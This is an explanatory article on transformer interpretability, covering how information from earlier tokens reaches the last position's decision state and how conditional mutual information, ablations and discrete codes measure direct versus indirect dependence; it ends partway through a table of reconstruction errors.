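# Measuring direct and indirect dependence of transformer outputs on earlier context

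## How earlier context reaches a transformer's prediction

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, in which each position in the sequence can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The model computes its prediction from the vector at the last position, so earlier tokens can affect the prediction only through that vector.

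Information from earlier context can reach the last position in the lower or upper layers of a transformer. Halfway through the network, the vector at that position may already contain everything the output will use from the opening sentence, or the upper layers may still have to retrieve it from that sentence's positions. Both cases can produce the same next token from the same prompt, so researchers try to tell them apart with statistics on the model's internal vectors and with experiments that damage the model or its input. These two approaches measure different things, and treating them as equivalent causes a good deal of confusion.

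### The grid of layers and positions

The blogger nostalgebraist uses the sentence "Fido is a dog" to explain the layout of the computation in an undated post, *information flow in transformers*. A decent model should continue a similar prompt, "Fido is a good", with "dog". The clue that a dog is being described comes from the name "Fido", three places before "good", and not from "good" itself.

The model first swaps each of the four tokens for an embedding, a list of numbers fixed in training (1,600 of them in the largest GPT-2, 4,096 in Llama 2-7B). The embeddings then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Write h(t, ℓ) for the hidden state, the vector at position t after layer ℓ, with h(t, 0) as the embedding. Leaving out normalisation, Ferrando,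 Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give each layer as two additions:

m(t, ℓ) = h(t, ℓ−1) + Attention[h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1)]

h(t, ℓ) = m(t, ℓ) + MLP[m(t, ℓ)]

Each part of the transformer adds its result to what is already at a position, so researchers call the running total the position's "residual stream". This picture goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

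The attention part consists of several heads. At position t, a head computes a query vector, and at every position up to t it computes a key vector and a value vector. It scores how well the query matches each key, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights. In causal attention, the model sets the scores for positions after t to minus infinity, so their weights are zero.

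The hidden states for the four tokens form a grid, with one column per token from left to right and one row per layer from bottom to top, starting with the embeddings in the bottom row. A two-layer model therefore has three rows and twelve hidden states. Information can move up within a column. Attention can also carry it to the right, but each step to the right also moves it up one row, because a layer's attention takes its input from the row below. Information never moves left or down. So h(4, 1), the state at "good" after the first layer, can contain the embedding of "Fido" but not anything the first layer computed at Fido's position, which can reach "good" only in layer 2.

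Deep transformers are restricted in how they use earlier text. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) points out that the lower layers at a new position can access only half-processed versions of that text, although the finished versions are already in memory. Information from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only through the token the model emits, which enters the bottom layer at the next position. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) puts the capacity of this route at about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000.

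The cell at the top right, h(4, 2), determines the prediction. The model multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2025) calls h(4, 2) the decision state because it fully specifies the distribution of the next token. Y denotes this decision state. At a chosen lower layer, R denotes the state at the last position (the recent state), and A denotes the states at all the positions before it (the earlier states). The question is then how much of the information A contains about Y is already in R.

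### Paths from an early token to the output

In the two-layer model, information from "Fido" can reach the top right cell by four paths, which differ in the column it occupies after layer 1. It can stay in its own column and move to the "good" column in layer 2, or move to the "good" column in layer 1 and stay there. These two paths are direct, because a single attention step takes the information from Fido's position to the last one. On the other two paths, which are relayed, the information moves to the "is" or "a" column in layer 1 and then to the "good" column in layer 2. Information from "good" itself has only one path, straight up its own column. The number of paths from "Fido" grows quickly with depth, reaching 364 in a twelve-layer model with the same four columns, while the number from "good" remains one.

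Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, built a theorem on this count. They take the derivative of the final state at the last position with respect to a given input token, and show that its size cannot exceed a constant times a sum over all the paths from that token, with each path weighted by the attention along it. Early tokens have more terms in the sum. But this is an upper bound, and the proof treats the attention weights as independent of the input and normalisation as a constant. The bound shows how much an early token could influence the final state, but a trained model may well put nearly all its attention on a handful of paths.

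There is decent evidence that real models use relays in a narrow case. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that Llama 2-7B stores as single tokens and split them into several pieces, such as "ant-ic-ipa-tion". They scored how closely the vector at the last piece resembled the one the model computes for the whole word. Then they paired words that differed only in the first piece, one that the model reassembled well and one that it reassembled badly, and copied the hidden states at the middle pieces from the bad run into the good one. Because the middle pieces were the same in both words, any resulting drop in the score had to come from information that the middle positions had picked up from the first piece.

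The score fell by up to 9% for three-piece words and 21% for five-piece words. Each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, and the window moved up by roughly one layer per position, as expected if the positions relay information. The 21% drop doesn't measure the share of information that travels by relay, because each swap changed only one layer and the relays are partly redundant. Swapping all the middle positions together lowered the score 1.4 to 1.6 times as much as the single swaps added up. These results also come from single words and may not hold for documents several pages long.

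### Three meanings of "direct"

The word "direct" causes confusion in this literature because people use it relative to different things, such as a layer, a route, or a component of the network.

In the layer sense, one picks a layer and asks what R already holds there. What the output owes to earlier context through R is indirect dependence at that layer. What later attention still brings in from A, beyond what R already holds, is direct dependence. The route sense asks only whether attention went straight from the earlier position to the last. The two senses sort the same four paths differently when one cuts the example model after layer 1:

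| Where Fido's information sits after layer 1 | Route | Dependence at layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Fido" | direct | direct |
| "is" | relayed | direct |
| "a" | relayed | direct |
| "good" | direct | indirect |

The last column applies only if each path carries information the others don't. If R already holds the same fact from another path, fetching it from "is" adds nothing, so there is effectively no direct dependence.

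In the layer sense, the amount of direct dependence also varies with the layer. At the embedding row, R is just the last token, so everything that comes from earlier context is direct dependence. At the top row, R and Y are the same vector, so no direct dependence is left. Busigin and Pinter measured the change between these two rows for their split words by transplanting the last piece's hidden state, one layer at a time, from the well-assembled word into the badly assembled one. For two-piece words, the state after Layer 2 (they count from zero) was enough to close 80% of the gap between the well-assembled and badly assembled words. Six-piece words took until Layer 6, which is still only about a fifth of the way up the network, so context of this kind moves into the recent state early.

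Other context seems to arrive very late. The post *interpreting GPT* applies GPT-2's unembedding matrix to hidden states in the middle of the network, as if each were the last, to see what the model would predict from there. In one test text, the first sentence says that people sometimes use the word "plasma" for a state of matter. The second begins "Other times, when people say", and GPT-2 continues with "plasma". The word becomes prominent in these predictions only in the very last layers. Attention may have brought it in at that point, but the hidden states could also have carried it for twenty layers in a form that the method misses. The method shows only what a state holds in the form of a prediction, and the post warns that other information may also be present.

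The component sense concerns parts of the network rather than positions in the text. When a head adds its vector to the stream at the last position, some of the effect goes straight to the logits and some goes through later heads and MLPs that read the altered stream. Papers differ on which of these effects count as direct. Ferrando and colleagues
 count an effect through an MLP as indirect. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), an analysis of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, freezes all the other attention heads but lets the MLPs recompute, so its "direct effect" on the logits includes whatever passes through MLPs. Under either definition, a large direct effect does not show which position the head's information came from, or how many intermediate positions it passed through before reaching the head.

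The primer's term "direct path" can also mislead. It refers to the path that runs from a token's embedding to the unembedding matrix without any attention. For the next-token prediction, this path carries only the last token, so it is the one path in the network that carries no earlier context.

### The last token and the last hidden state

In the running example, the last token is "good". Its hidden state at layer ℓ is h(4, ℓ), which can contain information from the whole prompt from layer 1 upwards. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a three-token prompt of "refund", "order" and "please", where the final vector is at the position of "please" but combines information from all three words.

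The claim that the output depends mostly on the last token is very different from the claim that it depends mostly on the last hidden state. If the output depended mostly on the last token, one could cut the prompt down to "good" with little effect on the prediction. But the output can depend mostly on the last hidden state even when the whole prediction depends on "Fido", provided that attention has already carried information about "Fido" into that state. Papers sometimes word one claim as if it were the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attribute most of the dependence between the latest stretch of text and the decision state to "the final prefix token", but their calculation holds fixed a summary of the hidden state at that position. A reader who takes that phrase literally will think that the model barely uses anything before the last word.

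A single vector, the model's state at the last position, can in principle hold the entire prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that for a model initialized from any ordinary continuous distribution and trained by gradient descent, with probability one no two different prompts produce exactly the same last-position state. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models.

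Barbero and colleagues showed that, if positional information fades with distance, repeating the last token of a sequence changes the final state by an amount that approaches zero as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, with a run of identical digits, the difference was near the limit of machine precision at a length of around 50.

I don't think these results contradict each other, since two vectors can differ and still be too close for the model to give different answers.

 

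The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that quantisation, the rounding that lets models run with fewer resources, can create collisions. A unique vector also doesn't make the prompt easy to recover. Their recovery algorithm needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last one alone to future work. Taken literally, the theorem also implies that A adds nothing once R is known exactly, so any measurement of what A adds depends on how coarsely one describes R.

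### Entropy, mutual information and KL divergence

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable Y with a finite set of values is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If the next word is "dog" or "cat" with equal probability, the entropy is 1 bit. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, it falls to 0.47 bits. For 100,000 equally likely tokens, it is 16.6 bits, which is where the figure of 17 bits per emitted token comes from. Hidden states are vectors of real numbers, so researchers usually sort them into a finite set of labels before applying these formulas.

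Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, on average:

I(A;Y) = Σ p(a,y) log₂ [p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y))]

Suppose half of all prompts name Fido and half name Tom. The next word is "dog" in three quarters of the Fido prompts and "cat" in the rest, and these proportions are reversed for the Tom prompts. The mutual information between the name and the next word is then 0.19 bits. If the name always determined the next word, the mutual information would be 1 bit.

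Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows R:

I(A;Y|R) = H(Y|R) − H(Y|A,R)

Here H(Y|R) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once R is known. Suppose the name always determines the animal, and R indicates the right animal in 90% of prompts. Knowing R leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the name as well leaves none, so the conditional mutual information is 0.47 bits. If R were always right, the conditional mutual information would be zero, even though the name alone would still provide one bit of information about the animal.

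The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

Suppose a model gives "dog" 75% and "cat" 25% on the intact prompt, and 50% each when "Fido" is deleted. The KL divergence of the intact distribution from the altered one is 0.19 bits. In the opposite direction it is 0.21 bits, so the order matters. KL divergence is closely related to mutual information, which is the average KL divergence between the distribution of Y given A and the distribution of Y overall.

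### Ablation and association

An ablation removes or overwrites part of a model or its input and compares the new output with the old, often by KL divergence. The target can be a stretch of text, an attention link between two positions, a hidden state or a whole attention head. Ferrando and colleagues list the usual replacements for an internal vector: zeros, its average over other prompts, its value on one other prompt, or its value when noise is added to the input.

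The value used to replace a head's output affects the result. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) notes that if a head never outputs a zero vector in normal running, zeroing it gives later heads an input unlike any they normally receive. Some of the damage to the prediction may then come from the unusual input rather than from the missing information. The measured damage can also understate the head's contribution, because later components sometimes compensate for the loss.

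Mutual information is computed from unmodified runs, and it can disagree with an ablation in either direction. Suppose that in layer 1 the states at both "is" and "good" take in the name "Fido", and that in layer 2 no head at the last position gives "is" any weight. Across prompts with different names, the state at "is" predicts the animal perfectly and shares a full bit with Y, but overwriting that state after layer 1 does not change the prediction. Conversely, a marker that opens every prompt has the same hidden state every time, so that state has zero entropy and shares no information with anything. The heads may still give it heavy weight, and zeroing it could severely disrupt the output.

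No attention follows the final layer, so the final-layer states at earlier positions cannot affect the decision state. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues nonetheless report their highest mutual information with the decision state in the last layers, and appreciable values for text well back in the prompt. For any final-layer stretch that excludes the last position, that information can only be association, because both vectors reflect the same text.

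The same caution applies to probes, small classifiers trained to read a property off a hidden state. An accurate probe shows that the property correlates with the state, but Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is not evidence that the model uses the property. Correlational and causal evidence do sometimes agree. In the split-word experiments, a probe on the last piece's hidden state could predict whether the model would reassemble the word, and Busigin and Pinter report that the probe and their transplants identified the same early layers.

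## What conditional mutual information tests

The mutual information between the earlier states A and the decision state Y includes everything A can predict about Y, even what attention has already copied into the recent state R. Conditional mutual information measures only what A tells us about Y beyond what R already does. A short derivation relates it to the unconditional mutual information.

### Two ways to divide one total

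Together, A and R provide this much information about Y:

I(A,R;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A,R)

Subtracting H(Y|R) and adding it back turns the right-hand side into two differences:

I(A,R;Y) = [H(Y) − H(Y|R)] + [H(Y|R) − H(Y|A,R)]

The first bracket is I(R;Y) and the second is I(A;Y|R). The same step with H(Y|A) divides the total differently. The two results are the two forms of the chain rule for mutual information:

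I(A,R;Y) = I(R;Y) + I(A;Y|R)

I(A,R;Y) = I(A;Y) + I(R;Y|A)

The total is the same whether we learn A or R first, but the division between them depends on the order, because we count any information they share towards whichever comes first. In the earlier example of Fido and Tom, where R indicates the right animal in 90% of prompts, R provides 0.53 bits if we learn it first, and the name provides the other 0.47. If we learn the name first, it provides the whole bit and R adds nothing.

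I(A;Y|R) is the most information about Y that later attention could still gain from the earlier positions. I(R;Y|A) is the information about Y that the last position adds when all the earlier ones are already known. Under causal attention, A is computed without the last token, so I(R;Y|A) largely reflects what that token contributes. If layer 1 copies every relevant fact from the earlier text into R, I(A;Y|R) drops to zero, but I(R;Y|A) doesn't change because the earlier positions still hold those facts. Therefore, only I(A;Y|R) can show that earlier context has reached R.

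### What a value of zero means

One can also write conditional mutual information as an average KL divergence:

I(A;Y|R) = Σ p(a,r) D[p(y|a,r) ‖ p(y|r)]

Conditional mutual information averages, over combinations of a and r, the KL divergence between the distribution of Y given both and its distribution given r alone. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The average is therefore zero only if R is sufficient for predicting Y, meaning that once r is known, a makes no difference to the prediction in any combination that occurs.

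*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) defines predictive sufficiency in the same way, with a summary of the context in place of R and the next token in place of Y. A sufficient summary can leave out most of the text. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin lands heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Predicting the next toss requires only the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. After two heads and one tail, in any order, the probability of another head is 68%.

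When a summary isn't sufficient, the conditional mutual information is the average increase in prediction loss from relying on it. Chedid gives an example with two equally likely contexts that lead to the same summary. The next-token probabilities are 90% and 10% in one context, and 10% and 90% in the other. The best prediction from the summary is 50% each, which adds 0.53 bits of loss per token compared with knowing the context. If the model's output layer produces 60% and 40% instead, the loss rises by another 0.03 bits. Only the 0.53 bits are conditional mutual information, because the extra 0.03 come from poor use of the summary, not from information missing from it.

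Quite different computations can give a conditional mutual information of zero. The earlier text may be irrelevant to the prediction, or attention may already have copied everything relevant into R. The upper layers may even retrieve a fact from the earlier positions when R also contains it.

### Copies and exclusive-or

Suppose A, R and Y are bits that are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. Either A or R alone then provides 1 bit of information about Y. But R fully determines Y, so A adds no information once R is known, and I(A;Y|R) is zero.

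Two different networks could produce these numbers. In one, the upper layers pass the bit in R to the output. In the other, they read the bit from A instead of using that copy. A, R and Y have the same joint distribution in both networks, so no calculation on unmodified runs can distinguish them. Flipping the bit in A after the chosen layer would distinguish them, because it would change the output of the second network but not the first.

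Let A and R be independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let Y be their exclusive-or, which is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. For example, a prompt might say whether a lamp starts on or off (A) and then whether someone pressed its switch (R), with Y being whether the lamp is on at the end. Neither A nor R alone helps to predict Y, so I(A;Y) and I(R;Y) are both zero. But given R, A determines Y. H(Y|R) is 1 bit and H(Y|A,R) is zero, so I(A;Y|R) is 1 bit.

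| Example | A alone | R alone | A added to R | R added to A | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fido or Tom, R right 90% of the time | 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |

(All values are in bits.)

Unconditional mutual information is therefore a poor measure of what A adds. A researcher who computed only the mutual information between Y and each position separately would count the same bit twice in the first example and find no dependence in the second.

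The two effects can also cancel. Suppose Y consists of two independent bits. A and R both contain the first, and the second is the exclusive-or of a further bit in A and a further bit in R. Then I(A;Y) is 1 bit because A contains the first bit of Y, and I(A;Y|R) is 1 bit because A determines the second once R is known. Equal values therefore don't show that A and R are unrelated. Separating the overlap (redundancy) from the information that only the combination provides (synergy) requires further definitions.

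### The embedding row and the top row

I(A;Y|R) measures all the information about Y that the earlier context adds when R is taken at the embedding row, where it is just the last token. It must be zero at the top row, whatever A contains, because R is Y there.

These end points are useful checks on a calculation. At the bottom, one can group the prompts by their last token and measure the uncertainty about Y within each group, which requires no hidden states for R. At the top, a clearly positive value indicates an error. One possible cause is using different schemes to sort R and Y into labels, so that a vector's label as R does not determine its label as Y.

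There is also a useful identity for the rows in between. If A covers all the earlier positions, A and R together are the entire input to the remaining layers, and they determine Y exactly. H(Y|A,R) is then zero, so for a discrete Y:

I(A;Y|R) = H(Y|R)

To find out what all the earlier context adds, one then only has to measure how badly R alone predicts Y, without describing A.

This shortcut requires Y to be discrete, because a Y with a continuous density has infinite mutual information with anything that determines it exactly. It also requires A to include every earlier position. If A covers only one stretch of text, differences elsewhere in the prompt can leave Y uncertain even when A and R are known. Replacing the vectors in A and R with coarse labels can also leave Y uncertain.

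It also matters that Y is the decision state rather than the next word in the text. If "dog" follows a Fido prompt three quarters of the time and "cat" follows the rest, someone who knows the whole prompt still has 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the next word. The prompt fixes the decision state, so no uncertainty about that state remains.

### Depth moves information but adds none

No computation on a variable can increase the information it provides about something else. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Chedid applies it to a whole row of hidden states, one for each position. Write H(ℓ) for the row after layer ℓ, and X for the next token. A layer has no input apart from the row below it, so

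I(X;H(ℓ+1)) ≤ I(X;H(ℓ))

A single position isn't subject to this limit, because it also receives information from other positions. In the Fido example, the "good" column contains nothing about the name at the embedding row, but it may contain the full bit after one attention layer. The embedding row as a whole already contained that bit. According to Chedid, later layers reorganise information so that the output layer can use it more easily, even though they can't add to the total.

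If Y is the decision state, each row determines Y completely, so the total I(A,R;Y) stays at H(Y) in every layer. By the chain rule, this total is the sum of I(R;Y) and I(A;Y|R), so when I(R;Y) rises from one layer to the next, I(A;Y|R) falls by the same amount. The data-processing inequality doesn't require I(R;Y) to rise, though. The new R depends on both the old R and A, so an update could in principle remove information about Y as well as add it.

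This budget applies only to the full vectors. With coarse labels in place of the vectors, even the total can rise with depth, because the labels for one row depend on details of the previous row that the previous row's labels leave out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that mutual information with the decision state is highest in the last layers. This doesn't conflict with the inequality, because they measured labels for parts of the network rather than full vectors for complete rows.

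### Why raw hidden states give zero

Computing I(A;Y|R) at every layer doesn't work with raw hidden states, although the fixed budget suggests that the value should fall as context arrives at the last position. If the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, no two prompts share a last-position vector, so R identifies the prompt. The prompt fixes both A and Y, so I(A;Y|R) must be zero.

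Their main theorem concerns the final layer, but an appendix applies the same argument to a network cut off after an earlier layer. They need this result only for prompts that differ in the last token, but the argument doesn't depend on that restriction. At the embedding row, R is identical for prompts that end in the same token, but from layer 1 upwards it is different for every prompt. I(A;Y|R) therefore drops to zero at layer 1 and stays there, however the model computes its answer.

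A single layer is enough because softmax gives every earlier position some positive weight, so the last position can receive a trace of each earlier token in one step. These traces may be too small to matter to the prediction. When Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest last-position vectors were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Even the smaller distance is a thousand times the threshold of one millionth that they used for a collision. The size of the difference doesn't affect mutual information, as long as the vectors differ.

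The theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network would have the same drop at layer 1 and the same zeros in the layers above as a good language model. This is probably the clearest sign that the raw measure can't show how a model uses its context.

Using the raw decision state as Y causes a similar problem. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and followed each with the prompt "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next-token prediction was "dog" every time, but the last-position vectors all differed. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 6.2 apart. If the passages are all different and equally likely, the raw vector contains 13.3 bits about which passage came before the prompt. With that vector as Y, all 13.3 bits count as information about the decision, even though the predicted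 word contains none of them.

### How far the theorem applies

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last-position vectors as a function of the network's parameters. They assume that every component is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around each point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter settings with no volume. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different vectors therefore rules out the possibility that the distance is zero everywhere.

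They construct such a network for every pair of prompts. If the prompts differ in length or in the last token, suitable embeddings separate them. If they differ only at earlier positions, one attention head in the first layer can attend almost entirely to the first position where they differ. A random draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of landing in a set with no volume. The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so there are finitely many prompts and the result holds for all pairs at once. Finally, they show that gradient descent can't concentrate a continuous distribution of parameters on a set with no volume, so training preserves the property.

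Several assumptions don't quite match how developers build large models:

- The theorem covers gradient descent, including its mini-batch versions, with step sizes between 0 and 1. Developers usually train large models with Adam or a similar optimiser, which the proof doesn't cover.
- All the initial parameters have to come from a distribution with a density. In practice, developers often start the scale parameters of normalisation layers at exactly one and the biases at exactly zero. The first half of the proof seems to survive this, because its example networks work with those values. The second half would need a further argument.
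- The activation functions have to be analytic. GELU qualifies, but ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, doesn't.
- Someone could still build collisions by hand, for example by giving two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding.

These gaps don't give much reason to expect collisions in practice. In a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, the researchers took the ten prompts with the closest last-position vectors and appended every token in the vocabulary to each. This produced more than 343 billion pairs per model and no collisions. They also found none after reducing the weights of several models to four or eight bits. The closest pairs they found in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were pieces of Python code that differed only in the newlines at the end. The runs of repeated digits that Barbero and colleagues studied come much closer to a collision, but ordinary text contains few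 of them.

A researcher who estimates probabilities by counting would run into the same problem even without the theorem. If all 100,000 vectors in a sample are different, each occurs once, with a single value of Y. R then predicts Y perfectly within the sample, and the estimate of I(A;Y|R) is zero, even if the vectors are random noise.

### Limiting what counts as information

To get an informative value, one has to ignore some of the distinctions in R, limit how well a predictor can use them, or intervene in the network.

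Ignoring distinctions between vectors means replacing them with coarse labels. Suppose the choice between Fido and Tom shifts one coordinate of R by 0.001 after layer 1 and by 1 after layer 6, and nothing else in R depends on the name. If the name determines Y and A holds the name, I(A;Y|R) is zero at both layers for the raw vectors. Rounding the coordinate to the nearest tenth removes the name from R at layer 1 but not at layer 6. The value is then 1 bit at layer 1 and zero at layer 6, which matches the intuition that the name enters R between the two layers. Rounding to the nearest ten-thousandth makes the value zero at both layers again, so the result depends on the rounding as well as on the network.

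Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure mutual information between discrete codes, which a trained compressor assigns to groups of hidden states. They use codes for two practical reasons. Hidden states contain small variations from token positions, normalisation and attention noise, which they consider irrelevant to their questions, and estimates of mutual information between such large vectors have high variance. A more basic reason is that, by the injectivity theorem, even a perfect estimate of I(A;Y|R) from the raw vectors would be zero.

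Ustaomeroglu and colleagues acknowledge that absolute values of mutual information between coarse codes are not meaningful for the original hidden states, and that the number of codes limits how large these values can be. They therefore rely on comparisons within one setting.

A positive conditional value shows that A adds information to the code for the recent state R, which is weaker than showing that A adds information to R itself. Suppose the code for A keeps the name and the code for R drops it, even though the full R contains the name prominently and the upper layers read it from there. The calculation then gives a full bit of apparent direct dependence, entirely because the code for R omits the name.

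The alternative is to keep the full vectors and limit the method that extracts information from them. An undated blog post, *Information between tokens*, describes attempts to reconstruct prompts from the hidden states of Llama models. The method uses gradients to search for an input that produces matching states. Given the states at every position after the first layer of Llama 7B, it recovered "The sky is blue" plus an extra token. Without the states at the first two words, it still found "is" and "blue" but produced "masterlex" in place of "The sky". Larger trained models didn't solve the problem. The post concludes that attention passes too little information between positions to identify the missing words.

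That conclusion goes too far if the injectivity theorem applies to these models, because the states at the later positions then do identify the missing words and the search failed to find them. The search method can make a large difference. Nikolaou and colleagues tried to recover 20-token prompts from hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Their adaptation of an existing gradient-based method recovered nothing, while their own algorithm, which tests candidate tokens one position at a time, recovered every token.

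A failed gradient search can still be informative, because the upper layers of the network are also limited in what they can extract. A shift of 0.001 may be too small for them to use. But the upper layers don't work the same way as a gradient search, so a failed search is only weak evidence that they would fail too.

Chedid's example helps explain what a limited predictor measures. If the raw R identifies the prompt, it contains all the relevant information, so any shortfall in a prediction from R must come from poor use of that information. Measures of usable information give the drop in loss for a fixed class of predictors when they receive A as well as R. A positive value means that these predictors can use information from A that they can't extract from R, even though an ideal predictor could.

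Such measures can also violate the data-processing inequality. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues count this as a weakness of using a probe's loss to measure information, but it is arguably an advantage for tracking how context becomes available. A layer that enlarges the trace of the name from 0.001 to 1 adds no information in the strict sense, but a simple predictor may be able to use the name only after that layer.

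Interventions don't require choosing a code or a predictor, because the network's own upper layers compute the output from the states. An intervention overwrites A after the chosen layer, leaves R unchanged, and runs the rest of the network. The output can change completely even when I(A;Y|R) is exactly zero for the raw states. This happens if an ideal observer could work out the name from the faint trace of "Fido" in R, but the upper layers don't use that trace and read the name from its original position instead.

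## Estimating conditional mutual information from hidden states

Replacing hidden states with discrete codes makes it possible to estimate mutual information by counting. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues produce these codes with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a neural network trained to compress each input to one of a fixed number of codes and then rebuild the input from that code alone. Counting is simple but requires a lot of data, and far more for conditional mutual information than for unconditional.

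### From hidden states to codes

The first step is to run a language model with frozen weights on many prompts and save its hidden states. In one of their experiments, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use web text and a model with eight layers, in which each hidden state is a vector of 512 numbers. One compressor, trained on single final-layer states, gives the code for the decision state Y. Another is trained on blocks of 16 consecutive states from one layer. Both stay fixed after training, so differences between layers or blocks can't come from retraining.

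The encoder reads a block with a small transformer and reduces it to a single vector r. A codebook holds K vectors, e₁ to e_K, which training adjusts along with the rest of the compressor. The block's code is the index of the codebook vector nearest to r:

k* = argmin over k of ‖r − e_k‖²

The decoder tries to reconstruct all 16 hidden states from that codebook vector alone. The codebook has 1,024 entries for blocks and 64 for decision states, so a code can hold at most 10 bits about a block and 6 bits about a decision state.

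Training minimises a loss with four parts:

L = L_rec + λ_q L_vq + λ_cos L_cos + λ_ent L_ent

- **Reconstruction**, L_rec, is the squared difference between the original hidden states and the decoder's output.
- **Quantisation**, L_vq, is ‖sg[r] − e‖² + β‖r − sg[e]‖², where e is the chosen codebook vector and sg marks a quantity that training treats as constant. The first term pulls the codebook vector towards the encoder's output, and the second pulls the output towards the codebook vector.
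- **Diversity**, L_cos, is the average squared cosine similarity between different codebook vectors. It pushes them to point in different directions.
- **Entropy**, L_ent, is meant to stop the compressor from using only a few codes. It takes a soft version of the assignment, with p_k proportional to exp(−α‖r − e_k‖²), and penalises low entropy in p.

Choosing the nearest codebook vector provides no useful gradient, because a small change in r usually leaves the choice unchanged. Training therefore copies the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output.

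The entropy term, as printed, doesn't quite match its purpose, which is to encourage even use of the codebook across the whole dataset. It rewards each input for lying at similar distances from many codes. Averaging p over a batch before taking the entropy would target even use more directly. To prevent disuse, the researchers also reset codes that no input has chosen for some time and occasionally hide a random subset of the codebook during training.

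After training, both compressors encode the dataset. The plug-in estimate substitutes the observed frequencies of code pairs for the probabilities in the mutual information formula. Suppose there are two codes on each side and 100 samples, with 40 samples in each of the two matching pairs and 10 in each of the two mismatched pairs. The matching pairs contribute 0.8 × log₂(0.40/0.25) and the mismatched pairs contribute 0.2 × log₂(0.10/0.25), for a total of 0.28 bits.

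The compressor for blocks never uses Y in training. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues see this as an advantage over probes, since the compressor can't learn a shortcut from the block to the target. But without Y, the loss doesn't favour the features that matter for the next token. Minimising squared error leads the compressor to keep whatever varies most, so it may discard a small but decisive difference, such as the one between Fido and Tom.

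### Three tests with a known answer

To validate the pipeline, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built pairs of variables whose mutual information they could calculate. A takes one of 1,024 labels with equal probability. B equals A with probability p_v, and is otherwise one of the other 1,023 labels at random. With h(p_v) as the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities p_v and 1 − p_v,

I(A;B) = 10 − h(p_v) − (1 − p_v) log₂ 1,023

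This is 10 bits if B always copies A and about 4 bits if it does so half the time.

They then replaced the labels with hidden states. In the first test, each value of A was replaced with a trained model's states on one random ten-token prompt, at every position and in every layer but the last, a total of 84,480 numbers. Each value of B was replaced with one final-layer state of 768 numbers. They trained compressors on these states, without access to the labels, and compared the mutual information between the resulting codes with the true value.

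The second test gives each label 16 versions: a random prompt and 15 copies of it with one token changed. The researchers also added noise to the states during training. In the third test, the 16 versions are unrelated random prompts, so nothing about the vectors indicates which ones share a label.

In all three tests, the estimates had the same order as the true values at every codebook size, and agreement improved as the codebook grew. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say this supports comparing values within one experiment.

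The preserved order is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly any compressor, even one that assigned codes at random, would preserve it, apart from sampling error. Raising p_v from 1/1,024 to 1 moves the joint distribution of A and B in a straight line from independence to a perfect copy. Under a fixed assignment of inputs to codes, the joint distribution of the codes also moves in a straight line from independence, and the overall frequency of each code stays the same. Mutual information is convex along such a line and starts at zero, so it can't fall as p_v rises.

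The better agreement with larger codebooks is more informative, but the researchers normalised the values separately for each codebook size, which hides how much information the codes lose. In the third test, randomly assigning the 16,384 versions on each side to 1,024 codes would keep only about 2 of the 10 bits when B always copies A, but the normalised value would still be 1. The tests also contain no third variable, so they don't check the estimation of conditional mutual information.

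The reconstruction errors give a more direct idea of how much the codes leave out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report the length of the error vector divided by the length of the original, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. They give these averages for three artificial tasks:

| Task | All prompt states in the layers used | One final-layer state |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing strings from an artificial grammar | 0.47 | 0.21 |
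| Finding short paths in a graph | 0.75 | 0.48 |
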